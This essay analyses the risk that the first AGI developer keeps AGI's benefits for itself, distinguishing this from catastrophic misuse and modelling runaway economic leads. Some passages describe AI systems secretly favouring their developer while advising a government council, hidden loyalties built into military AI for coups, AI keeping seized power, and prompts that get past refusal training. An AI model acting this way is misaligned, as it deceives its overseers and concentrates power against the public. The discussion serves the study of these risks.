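# What happens if the first developer of AGI keeps its benefits for itself

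## What does it mean to monopolise the benefits of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". Much of the writing on the risks of such systems concerns systems that act against their instructions and people who use them as weapons. But even if the system works and its owners wish nobody ill, most of the world could still get very little out of it.

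Suppose a company builds an AGI that obeys it perfectly. The company breaks no law, attacks nobody and pays the taxes it owes. It sells the public a weak version of the AGI and keeps the full one for itself. It uses the full version to design drugs and chips that it then patents, to trade on markets, and to run its own businesses more cheaply than anyone else can run theirs. Twenty years later, its owners are richer than most countries. Everyone else has a few better products, at prices the company chose, and has trouble finding work because the company needs so little human labour.

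What everyone else loses depends on what AGI can do, and money is only part of it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists higher living standards worldwide, deeper human knowledge and lower barriers to innovation as expected benefits. Bostrom describes larger benefits from superintelligence, including extreme prosperity and very long lives. If he is right, people the company leaves out could miss out on decades of life as well as income.

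### The control problem and the political problem

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016, technical report; published in *Global Policy* in 2017) describes this outcome as part of a discussion of whether AI developers should publish their code and ideas. Bostrom judges openness in the long term by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that such AI empowers to use it "in ways that promote the common good".

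Solving the control problem leaves open the political problem of whose intentions count. A perfect solution gives the designers an AI that does what they want, and they may want to get rich. The company in the example has solved the control problem completely. Better control techniques would not help the people outside it, and might even increase the owners' power, since the system would never refuse an instruction. Conversely, a project that has the interests of all humanity at heart can still lose control of what it builds.

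Under a heading about "a small group capturing the future", Bostrom describes one developer becoming powerful enough to "monopolize the benefits of advanced AI". The label "self-interested control" is a later gloss that does not appear in the paper. Bostrom moves between his own two phrases without comment, but they are not quite equivalent. Monopolising the benefits is about who gets the gains, while capturing the future is about whose preferences shape what comes next, perhaps for good. A company could profit greatly from AGI for a generation without settling anything permanently.

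Bostrom doesn't treat a monopoly on AGI's benefits as the worst possible outcome. He calls a lower chance of monopoly "attractive", but thinks the openness that lowers it would also tighten the race between developers and leave them less room for safety work. On balance, he judges the political effects of a tighter race to be negative for anyone who wants to minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. He says that how bad a monopoly would be depends partly on whose preferences one expects to prevail.

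Note 23 of Bostrom's paper makes a monopoly look worse. In it, Bostrom takes the standpoint of someone who cares mainly about people now alive, and assumes that each extra unit of resources benefits a person less than the one before. On that assumption, whether someone gets a real share of a future civilisation's wealth or none matters far more than whether the share is large or small. The harm of a monopoly would then come mostly from leaving some people with nothing, and a very unequal split in which everybody got something would lose comparatively little. This is a substantial qualification, and it bears on any claim that the paper shows Bostrom either fears or dismisses a monopoly.

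### Income, control and use

Monopolising the benefits of AGI means that one small group decides who gains from AGI and keeps most of the gain. A self-interested group is a company, faction or state leadership that uses AGI mainly for its own wealth, power or aims, whether or not it wishes to harm anyone else.

That definition involves three matters that people often confuse: who owns the income from the system, who controls it, and for whose good it is used. In a corner shop they coincide, because the shopkeeper owns the takings, decides what to stock and runs the place for the family's benefit. In a large AI company they can be separate. Bostrom hints at the difference in his January 2017 slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. He warns of a small group that "monopolizes all the benefits", and closes by advising a credible commitment to sharing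 "benefits and influence", either of which could be shared without the other.

Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, is a real case of income and control coming apart. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, goes through the classes of stock in the company's October 2026 filing for a public offering:

- Class F is a single share. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds it. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and no claim on profits at all.
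- Class T is also a single share with no claim on profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds it and uses it to elect a majority of the board.
- Class N carries the same claim on profits as ordinary stock but no votes, except where the law requires them. Its holders include Amazon and Google.
- Class A is what the public can buy. It has both profits and votes, but all the Class A shares together can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote.

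So Amazon and Google receive income from Anthropic but don't control it, while the trustees have a good deal of control and no share of the income. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangements to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". The founders own ordinary stock, but their votes don't depend on how much they own. Before the filing, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2% of the firm. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they all keep that pledge, a great deal of income will go to other people, but the 50.1% won't change hands.

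Control can also become separated from income without anyone planning it. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage investments for other people. Together they control about a quarter of the voting rights in the large American companies of the S&P 500 index, according to figures cited in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). The three firms' managers cast those votes, while the gains on the shares go to a large number of savers.

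What AGI is used for can change without changing who earns income from it or who controls it. The imaginary company, with the same owners and board, could use the same system to develop cheap vaccines and better crops and sell them at a modest margin, which would change billions of lives. A system can therefore serve everyone even when access to it is restricted. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from access to such a tool, and somebody could use it to find new toxins. A designated user could run it under tight limits while the medicines go to anyone who needs them.

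The benefits of AGI can also be monopolised when its income is public and its formal chain of control is democratic. A state-owned AGI might pay all its profits into the public treasury and have operators who answer to an elected minister. If the minister used it to make sure of winning every future election, it would still be serving one politician.

Seger and colleagues make slightly different distinctions. They find four things that people mean by "democratising" AI: wider use, wider participation in development, a wider spread of profits, and wider influence over decisions about all of these. By "use" they mean access, so the drug tool can score badly on use and still benefit everyone. They give influence over decisions priority over the rest. On their account, spreading access or profits is good only if the people affected would want it, and a fair public process might well restrict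 a dangerous tool.

A founder who has sole control of an AGI and gives away nearly all the proceeds is an awkward case for the definition of monopolisation. The founder decides who benefits but doesn't keep the benefits, so this is not a monopoly of benefits. But everyone else's share depends on one person's continued goodwill, and Seger and colleagues warn that philanthropy can be an inconsistent way to redistribute wealth. Someone who cares only about living standards might accept this arrangement, but anyone who cares about having a say would not, however much money they received.

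### Why a singleton is a different matter

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but the definition doesn't specify whom they serve. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic, although discussions of this subject often use the term as if it meant rule by a clique.

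In the 2017 paper, Bostrom concludes that one can oppose capture by a small group and still favour a singleton. A world republic that owned the only AGI and let its citizens vote on how to divide the proceeds would be a singleton with no capture. The imaginary company monopolises the benefits of AGI by keeping most of the gain, but there is no singleton because some two hundred governments go on arming and quarrelling with no authority above them.

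Bostrom's 2005 note describes a state, an elite group or an individual that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it "to harm the rest of humanity or to appropriate enormous amounts of resources". The winner might then form a singleton, he observes, but a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. A singleton could therefore either prevent capture or make it complete. Bostrom warns that when a single state goes wrong, rival states can overtake it and some of its people can leave, but neither check would work against a bad singleton.

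A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, defines it as enough for "complete world domination" and adds that it is relative to circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In the 2017 paper, the possible holder is an AI system or a coalition of them, whereas in the 2005 note it is people. Whether anyone is likely to gain such a lead is a separate question, and monopolisation doesn't strictly require one. The imaginary company can monopolise the benefits without dominating a government, as long as rivals can't copy its system and the state leaves it alone.

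### Who the group could be

"A small group" could mean several quite different sets of people, and the reasons for concern change with them.

Founder control is a problem because so much depends on the aims of a few people and the usual commercial check is missing. Anthropic's filing states that buyers of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, overrule the trust. But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its vote follows the split among public shareholders, and the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Founder control of some kind is common, since Lichtenberg reports that 41%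 of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Ordinary shareholders are far more numerous and less likely to have a private goal in common, so the worry is mainly about who is left out. Bostrom notes in the 2025 paper that the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and people in poor countries would each have very little influence. A company that served its shareholders faithfully would therefore serve people in proportion to what they already own.

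A state may represent its own citizens better than a company would. But the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so by Bostrom's reckoning an American national project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. A state is also harder to restrain. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a government that sees a company becoming extremely powerful can seize it or threaten to, but no such check applies to a project that the government itself leads. Only the government's voters, if it has any, and other countries could restrain it, and those countries would have to threaten war or withhold parts that the leader needs to make chips.

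A faction within the country or company that develops AGI could also take control of it. Bostrom's 95.8% assumes that all Americans would really share control of an American project, which he thinks is optimistic. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. AGI could concentrate control further by automating much of the intelligence analysis, policing and military work that now requires many people's cooperation, so a few officials who controlled it might need nobody else's consent. The same could happen inside a company, where the people with working access to the most capable model may be neither its owners nor its directors. In both cases, formal ownership and voting rights would be a poor guide to who makes the decisions. A faction that overthrew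 its own government would be doing deliberate harm, unlike the imaginary company.

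## How does this differ from catastrophic misuse?

In catastrophic misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. A group might design a pathogen with AI and release it, or use AI to shut down a country's power stations. The imaginary company, which keeps its full AGI for itself and grows richer than most countries, doesn't set out to cause mass harm. But in both cases a few people use AI in a way that is bad for many others, and some writers call both misuse.

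### Attackers and owners

People who use a pathogen as a weapon want others to die, or want something, such as a surrender, that they can get only by threatening to kill. The company wants money. If everyone else prospered too, the attackers would have failed, but the company would have no reason to mind. The company could also become dominant without anyone having aimed for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that power was concentrating in the AI industry "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who ends up leading the fastest-growing companies. Amodei has a reason to prefer that account because he leads one of those companies, but it is believable.

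The kind of harm also differs. An attack leaves people worse off than they were, while the company mostly withholds improvements its customers could have had. That harm is visible only in comparison with a world in which the company shared. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because the company also needs very little human labour, and people who lose their wages are worse off than they were. Withheld gains can also be large. If AGI can add decades to people's lives, withholding it might deprive people of more years of life than many attacks would.

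Releasing a pathogen is a serious crime almost everywhere, and so is much of the preparation for it. The first company to develop AGI could keep the benefits for itself through patents, trade secrets and ordinary contracts, perhaps without ever committing a crime. However, a government that attacks a city with AI-guided weapons may be acting legally under its own laws, and a company that buys up its competitors may be breaking competition law. Even so, the police and courts that already exist to deal with attackers can do little about an owner who obeys the law.

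An attack also happens on a particular date, even if investigators take a while to work out what happened, whereas a monopoly on the benefits of AGI could form over two decades without starting on any particular day. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the future without any acute disaster, and possibly amid "continued biological survival and material prosperity". They describe a gradual transfer of authority through AI, which a company could bring about as well as a government. Slow harm leaves more time to respond, but no single event alerts people to it, and the company has more money each year to resist a response.

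Finally, misuse and a monopoly on benefits need different remedies. Against misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask for, limiting the most dangerous abilities to vetted users, and guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The developer carries out all of these measures, so it stays in charge. They would not stop the imaginary company from keeping the benefits, and restricted access might even suit it. Breaking up a monopoly on benefits requires changing who receives the income, who makes the decisions or what the system is for.

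The remedies for the two dangers can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that publishing the weights of a powerful model gives more people a chance to misuse it, while keeping such models in a few hands risks a massive concentration of power. Anyone who worries about only one of these dangers is likely to recommend a remedy that worsens the other.

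### Why both are political failures

Catastrophic misuse and a developer keeping AGI's benefits for itself can both happen when the AI works perfectly. Sienicki and Sienicki write that misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended". People who use AI to design a pathogen get the pathogen they asked for, and the company that keeps the benefits gets its profits. In Bostrom's terms, both can happen even if the control problem is solved. They are failures to solve the political problem, because the people AI empowers don't use it for the common good.

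That needs one qualification, because Bostrom defines control by what the designers intend, and the person who misuses a system is often somebody else. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to help with weapons, and a customer finds a prompt that gets the help anyway. The model has failed to do what its designers intended, so the misuse involves a fault in control as well as bad aims, and fixing that fault would stop the attack. There is no such fault to fix when the developer itself builds the weapon, or in the case of the imaginary company.

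### A gap in DeepMind's taxonomy

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts severe harms from AI into four areas, largely according to who, if anyone, meant to do harm:

- Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
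- Structural risks: many people, organisations or systems interact in a way that causes harm, and no change to one person's behaviour or one system would have prevented it.

The imaginary company doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Misuse is judged against the developer's intent, and the company's owners are not acting against their own intent. Misalignment and mistakes are ruled out because the AGI obeys the owners and knows what it is doing. Structural risk is the closest fit, but a change in one person's behaviour might be enough to prevent the harm, since the company could share its gains if the person with the deciding vote wanted to. The structural label would fit better if competition were so fierce that any company that shared its gains would lose its place to one that didn't.

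DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that the four areas overlap and don't cover everything. They chose the areas to group harms that call for similar countermeasures, and they set structural risks aside because those often need new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to supply. A scheme made for this purpose understandably leaves out harm that the developer chooses to do, so a company could carry out every measure the paper recommends against misuse and still monopolise the benefits of AGI.

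### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats the concentration of benefits as a separate kind of risk. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The study had three rounds, held from September to November 2025. Its 272 experts, from 37 countries, considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

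For each risk on which they claimed some expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as privacy and democratic norms. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are ("business as usual"), and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

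Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from an existing taxonomy. Harm that requires a person to wield AI as a weapon comes under weapons and cyberattacks, within a wider group of risks from malicious actors and misuse. "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" is in a different group, with unemployment and environmental damage. Its definition describes power and resources collecting among those who own or have access to powerful AI, and nobody has to intend any harm. The experts' answers for the two risks were close:

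| | Power centralisation | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe within five years, business as usual | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1–24.8%) | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| The same, with pragmatic mitigations | 11% | 12% |
| Average severity from 1 to 5, business as usual | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Share of experts naming it among their top three concerns | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Experts who claimed expertise in it | 80 | 84 |

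The intervals overlap too much for the table to support a ranking. But it does show that AI risk specialists consider power centralisation about as dangerous as AI-assisted weapons, which is striking because DeepMind's paper devotes much more space to misuse. Mitigations lowered the estimate for weapons by nine points and the estimate for power centralisation by seven. Weapons may be easier to deal with, or their estimate may have fallen further only because it started higher. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations. One expert thought power centralisation was especially hard to address because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

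These figures warrant caution. Saeri and colleagues present them as a summary of the experts' beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and such people may worry more than most. Research on long-range forecasting has also found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with a good record do. For power centralisation, the experts also had no comparable past cases to draw on.

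A larger difficulty here is that the study combines political power with the unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who answered 18% might have been imagining a dictatorship, a handful of trillionaires, or both. The study's harm scale probably gave more weight to the dictatorship. It covers ten areas, including deaths, direct financial loss, discrimination and democratic norms, where the top level is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". None of the ten counts benefits that people never receive. The imaginary company, which causes no deaths and does not interfere with elections, might therefore score very low, however much it kept. Its scenario would also last twenty years, well beyond the five that the study covers. Saeri and colleagues did not ask what the first developer of AGI would do, so their 18% does not estimate the chance that it keeps the benefits for itself.

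### When selfish use becomes misuse

Not everyone distinguishes keeping AGI's benefits for oneself from misusing it. Bostrom's 2017 paper illustrates the worry about monopoly with a 2015 remark by Elon Musk, then a founder of OpenAI, who called wide access "the best defense against the misuse of AI" because no "small set of individuals" would then have "AI superpower". Musk evidently meant misuse by such a small set. Some writers on AI safety likewise contrast "top-down misuse" by officials and elites, who might entrench their own values without regard to anyone else's, with "bottom-up misuse" by members of the public. If these usages are right, the imaginary company may already be misusing its AGI.

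It is easier to judge whether they are right by imagining the company becoming more aggressive in stages, starting with high prices. If the company uses its AGI to invent a drug and charges a hospital ten times what the drug costs to make, the hospital is worse off than it would be with a generous supplier, but no worse off than before the drug existed. Anyone who calls this misuse would have to say the same of many patents.

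In the next case, the company refuses access altogether. It won't sell in some countries, and it lets no outsider use the full AGI. In most respects this is like charging a very high price. It is harder to judge if people die for lack of a medicine that the company could supply for almost nothing. Many would think that as bad as killing them, and perhaps it is. But the wrong would be in withholding the medicine, so a safeguard designed to detect harmful uses of AI wouldn't prevent it.

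The company then tries to block rivals, and whether this is misuse depends on how it does so. Buying most of the world's advanced chips and patenting whatever its AGI invents are familiar commercial tactics, though competition authorities may object. If the company instead has its AGI break into a rival's computers and quietly corrupt the rival's next model, that is misuse, even though the motive is still profit, because the company is using AI to damage somebody else's property. The taxonomy that Saeri and colleagues used is consistent with this distinction. It classifies fraud and blackmail for personal advantage as misuse, and puts the wealth that comes from owning powerful AI under power centralisation.

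The distinction is less clear in politics. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario in which a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The American government, fearing China, puts all AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex and its partner could take over the council outright, but they don't need to, because their systems control what the other members see.

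Much of what Apex does would pass as ordinary lobbying and government contracting. It is misuse because the council's AI systems secretly favour Apex while everyone else believes their advice is honest. If Apex had argued openly for the merger and won, its power would still be worrying, but for reasons other than misuse.

At the last stage, the company or a faction inside a government takes over the state. 80,000 Hours describes three ways to do this with military AI. Officials might have the systems trained to obey one leader instead of the law. A developer might build in a secret loyalty to itself, which each generation of AI could pass to the next. Or someone with a large lead in hacking might disable or take control of many systems at once. Mature democracies almost never have coups, but plotters who commanded an army of machines would no longer need many people's cooperation. 80,000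 Hours grants that this may sound far-fetched, that armed forces will hopefully be careful about what they deploy, and that capturing one government falls far short of controlling the world.

People who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust it with enormous power while cutting out the people who might have kept it in check. The AI might be obedient, but if it turned out to have aims of its own, it could keep the power it had seized, and the political failure would also become a loss of control over AI.

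These cases suggest that selfish use becomes misuse when a group uses AI to take or destroy, by force, sabotage or deceit, something other people already have, such as their property, their vote or honest advice. Misuse becomes catastrophic when the group does this on a mass scale. Motive alone can't mark the boundary, since the company wants the same thing at every stage, and leaders of a coup may sincerely believe they are saving the country. The law alone can't mark it either, because whoever takes over a state can make the takeover legal afterwards. Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI risk fits this distinction fairly well. According to Gizmodo, it has separate headings for "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power", so misuse by someone who doesn't want to destroy anything still involves seizing power.

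One objection is that the line between keeping AGI's benefits and misusing it depends on what people already have a claim to. Someone who thinks AGI belongs to humanity, perhaps because developers trained it on humanity's writing, will say that the company took something from everyone from the start, and can reasonably call high prices misuse. The disagreement is then about ownership, so no definition of misuse will settle it.

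Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung offer a different reason for using the word "misuse" broadly. They think most cases in which a group pursues its goals and gives outsiders' interests no weight will "give rise to misuse". A company that cares nothing for outsiders has no reason of its own to stop at charging high prices if sabotage would be more profitable, and an AGI might make sabotage easy and hard to detect. 80,000 Hours likewise expects the routes to power to reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence, influence makes it easier to seize an institution, and whoever controls the institution can collect more wealth and control what people know.

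The early stages matter partly because they make the later ones possible, though not inevitable. Many selfish companies obey the law because breaking it costs more than it brings in, and the hypothetical company will probably do the same as long as someone can still penalize it.

### Would better alignment make things worse?

If misuse and monopoly both depend on an obedient system, research that makes AI more obedient could encourage both. Researchers call this work alignment, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define roughly as getting an AI to try to do what its designers or users want.

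The argument starts from the danger of misalignment. An AGI with goals its makers didn't intend might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. Alignment is the usual answer, but an AGI strong enough to overpower humanity is just as strong when it obeys, and whoever gives the orders controls that strength. Anyone who accepts that a misaligned AGI could dominate the world should therefore accept that the people in command of an aligned one could too. Alignment also makes long plans possible, because nobody can run a dictatorship or a business empire through a system that may stop cooperating halfway.

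Current methods give the argument some support. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Companies use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but it would also work for other aims, and a little further training can undo the harmlessness. Another method changes a model's internal activity directly and can make the model more or less honest. In constitutional AI, a technique related to the first method, an AI provides the feedback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that its inventors admitted the technique makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". They think some influential techniques probably raise the risk of misuse, but they looked at only a few and call the matter speculative.

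There are several replies, and most of them work better against attackers than against selfish owners.

The most direct way to avoid catastrophic misuse is to align AGI with everyone. Misuse endangers people whose interests the system ignores, so a system that took account of everyone's interests would have nobody to exploit. Alignment therefore need not lead to misuse in principle, but in practice developers choose whom the system serves, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that companies and nations have an incentive to favour themselves. Even an AGI that began by serving everyone might not continue to, because whoever holds its weights could retrain it.

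Another reply relies on alignment that is partial or fixed. An AGI given fixed, public-spirited goals would not help its developers if they later became greedy or tyrannical. This would hamper a monopolist more than an attacker, because an attacker may need the system's help only once, while the imaginary company needs it every day for twenty years. But a fixed system's goals can diverge from those of the people around it, which brings back the danger of an AGI nobody controls.

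An AGI might also refuse to be misused. A very capable system with that aim could be hard to fool, and research on robustness, meaning stable behaviour even when users try to trick a model, could help without making the system easier to redirect. However, customers don't want an assistant that resists them, and many safety researchers want systems that people can correct, and therefore also redirect. The selfish owner has the further advantage that its requests can look harmless. A request for a nerve agent looks harmful, but the imaginary company could build its whole monopoly out of requests like "design a cheaper chip" and "find the price that brings in the most revenue".

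Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more weight on governance. Slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making developers liable for harm could each reduce the danger from misaligned systems without adding to the danger from obedient ones. They also want companies to disclose how they balance their own interests against those of users and outsiders when training a model. These proposals are not an argument against alignment, since an AGI that doesn't obey anyone may not be beneficial either.

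Some technical work would help against the later stages of the company's progress. 80,000 Hours considers it quite feasible to audit models for hidden loyalties and to tighten security inside AI companies so that insiders can't secretly train AI to serve themselves. Developers could also train an AGI to refuse to help anyone, including themselves, overthrow a government. These measures wouldn't prevent high prices or closed access, which an AGI would object to only if its owners had trained it to weigh other people's interests against their own.

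## Could the first developer stay ahead long enough to exclude everyone else?

High prices and closed access work only while customers have no other supplier. If a second company builds an equally good AGI six months after the first, it can charge less, or sell to the countries the first company refused. A developer that wants to keep AGI's benefits for itself therefore needs a lasting lead, or a way to use a short lead to stop rivals from catching up.

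Leads in technology have usually faded, because rivals copy, invest and reorganise. People who expect AGI to be different mostly point to three feedback loops, each of which could widen an existing lead.

### Three feedback loops

The best-known feedback loop is in AI research. A company with the best AI can use it to design the next one, which is then better at designing the one after that. If this feedback is strong enough, the result is what researchers call an intelligence explosion. The loop favours the leader only if its research AI is better than anything rivals can get. A company that sold its best model to everybody would speed up its competitors' research along with its own, so the imaginary company has a reason to keep its full AGI in-house.

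Another feedback loop comes from people using the system. When they rely on it for real work, its developer learns where it fails and can train the next version on that experience. The better version then attracts more use. The imaginary company would gain less from this loop than a more generous company would, because the public would use only its weak version, but it would still learn a good deal from running its own businesses with the full one.

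The last feedback loop is financial. A company that earns more from AI can buy more chips and data centres, run more AI on them, and earn more again. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total kept rising. The loop is operating, but so far it hasn't stopped a smaller company from gaining on a larger one.

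### RAND's model of a runaway lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a February report for the research institute RAND, combines the three loops in one mathematical model to work out when they overpower the forces that let followers catch up. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which the leader's economic lead keeps widening until followers can no longer contest it. The term covers only the leader's capacity to dominate, not its intentions. The leader and the follower are whole economies, such as rival countries or blocs.

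The model tracks four main gaps between the leader and the follower. Each is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so a gap of zero means the two are equal.

- x is the technology gap: how much better the leader's AI is.
- z is the deployment gap: how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy.
- h is the hardware gap: how much more capacity the leader has for running AI.
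- y is the income gap. In the simplest case, where investment responds at once to higher productivity and hardware is plentiful, y = x + z.

The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages push up x, z and h. Once those advantages have faded, three equations determine what happens:

- yearly change in x = λ₁x + βz
- yearly change in z = ρx + λ₂z − τ(z − h)
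- yearly change in h = μy + λ₃h

The three λs measure how each gap affects its own growth. A negative λ means that the gap tends to close by itself as knowledge spreads to the follower. With a λ₁ of −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves about every five years. A positive λ₁ represents the research loop, in which a larger technology gap grows faster. β is the strength of learning from use, ρ is how much better technology leads to wider use, and μ is how much extra income leads to extra hardware. The τ term applies only when z is larger than h, meaning the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. In that case, h also replaces z in the first equation, because a developer learns only from AI that is running.

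If λ₁ is positive, the lead runs away for any values of the other terms within the ranges that Sytsma considers. If λ₁ is negative and hardware is plentiful, the lead still runs away when

β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

The left side is the strength of the loop between learning and use, and the right side is the strength of the forces closing the two gaps. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both gaps close quickly, with λs of −0.2, so the right side is 0.04. But β and ρ are both 0.9, which makes the left side 0.81, so the lead grows even though technology keeps leaking to the follower. In another illustration, where AI progress has stalled, the left side is only 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the two economies return to parity.

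When hardware is scarce, the money loop matters more, and the condition becomes

β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ)

Scarce chips can hold a leader back. In Sytsma's "stable gap" illustration, which uses one set of assumed parameter values, the lead would keep growing if hardware were plentiful, but the gap slowly closes when hardware is scarce. A leader that learns a lot from use and reinvests heavily can still overcome the shortage, which then mainly hurts the poorer follower.

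### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing each value at random from a wide range and following the two economies for 20 years. The two economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. The leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower in about half, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The remaining runs met the mathematical condition for a runaway lead, but the lead grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

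A longer head start barely changed whether a lead ran away, but it affected how large the lead became. When investment responded quickly, the gap reached a hundredfold in 45.8% of runs with a three-month head start and 62.0% of runs with a 24-month head start.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they can't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight, or some 2,500, would have had a positive λ₁ and therefore a self-reinforcing research loop from the start. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had such a loop. Roughly 78% of the runs with a loop therefore reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the runs without one, so the outcome depended mostly on whether λ₁ was positive.

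Sytsma sets the upper limit for λ₁ by assuming that automated research makes AI software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy's technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after leaks and imitation. The last assumption is close to what sceptics dispute. The leader's share could be far smaller if rivals automated their research at about the same time.

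Some other simplifications also favour a runaway lead, such as keeping the strength of each loop constant. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the endless divergence would become a very large but finite gap. The model also leaves out alliances and most other political responses. Because Sytsma doesn't examine how income is divided within each economy, the simulations can't show whether an AI company would keep the gains or other people in its country would share them.

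### Does it help to act early?

Sytsma also took each run that reached a hundredfold gap, restarted it from the moment when the leader was five times richer, and let the follower respond. Under "full-stack denial," the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. Under "ecosystem containment," the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

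| Response | Research loop? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Denial worked better when the follower acted before the leader was five times richer. When a research loop drove the lead, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of runs if the follower acted early, compared with 11.5% if it waited until the fivefold point. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. That seems right for leads driven by a research loop, but less so for other leads, where strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points and was three times as effective as weak denial.

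A follower that wants to act early must do so before it can tell which kind of lead it faces, and perhaps before a runaway lead exists. It also needs some control over the leader's chip supply. Most of the people the hypothetical company would exclude live in countries without that control.

### What a three-month lead is worth

People usually measure a lead in AI by time, saying for instance that one company is three months behind another. How much that matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. If capability doubles at a steady rate and the lag stays the same, the leader's advantage is

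2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If a rival is three months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is only 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times as capable as the rival. If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lag makes the leader 2³, or eight, times as capable.

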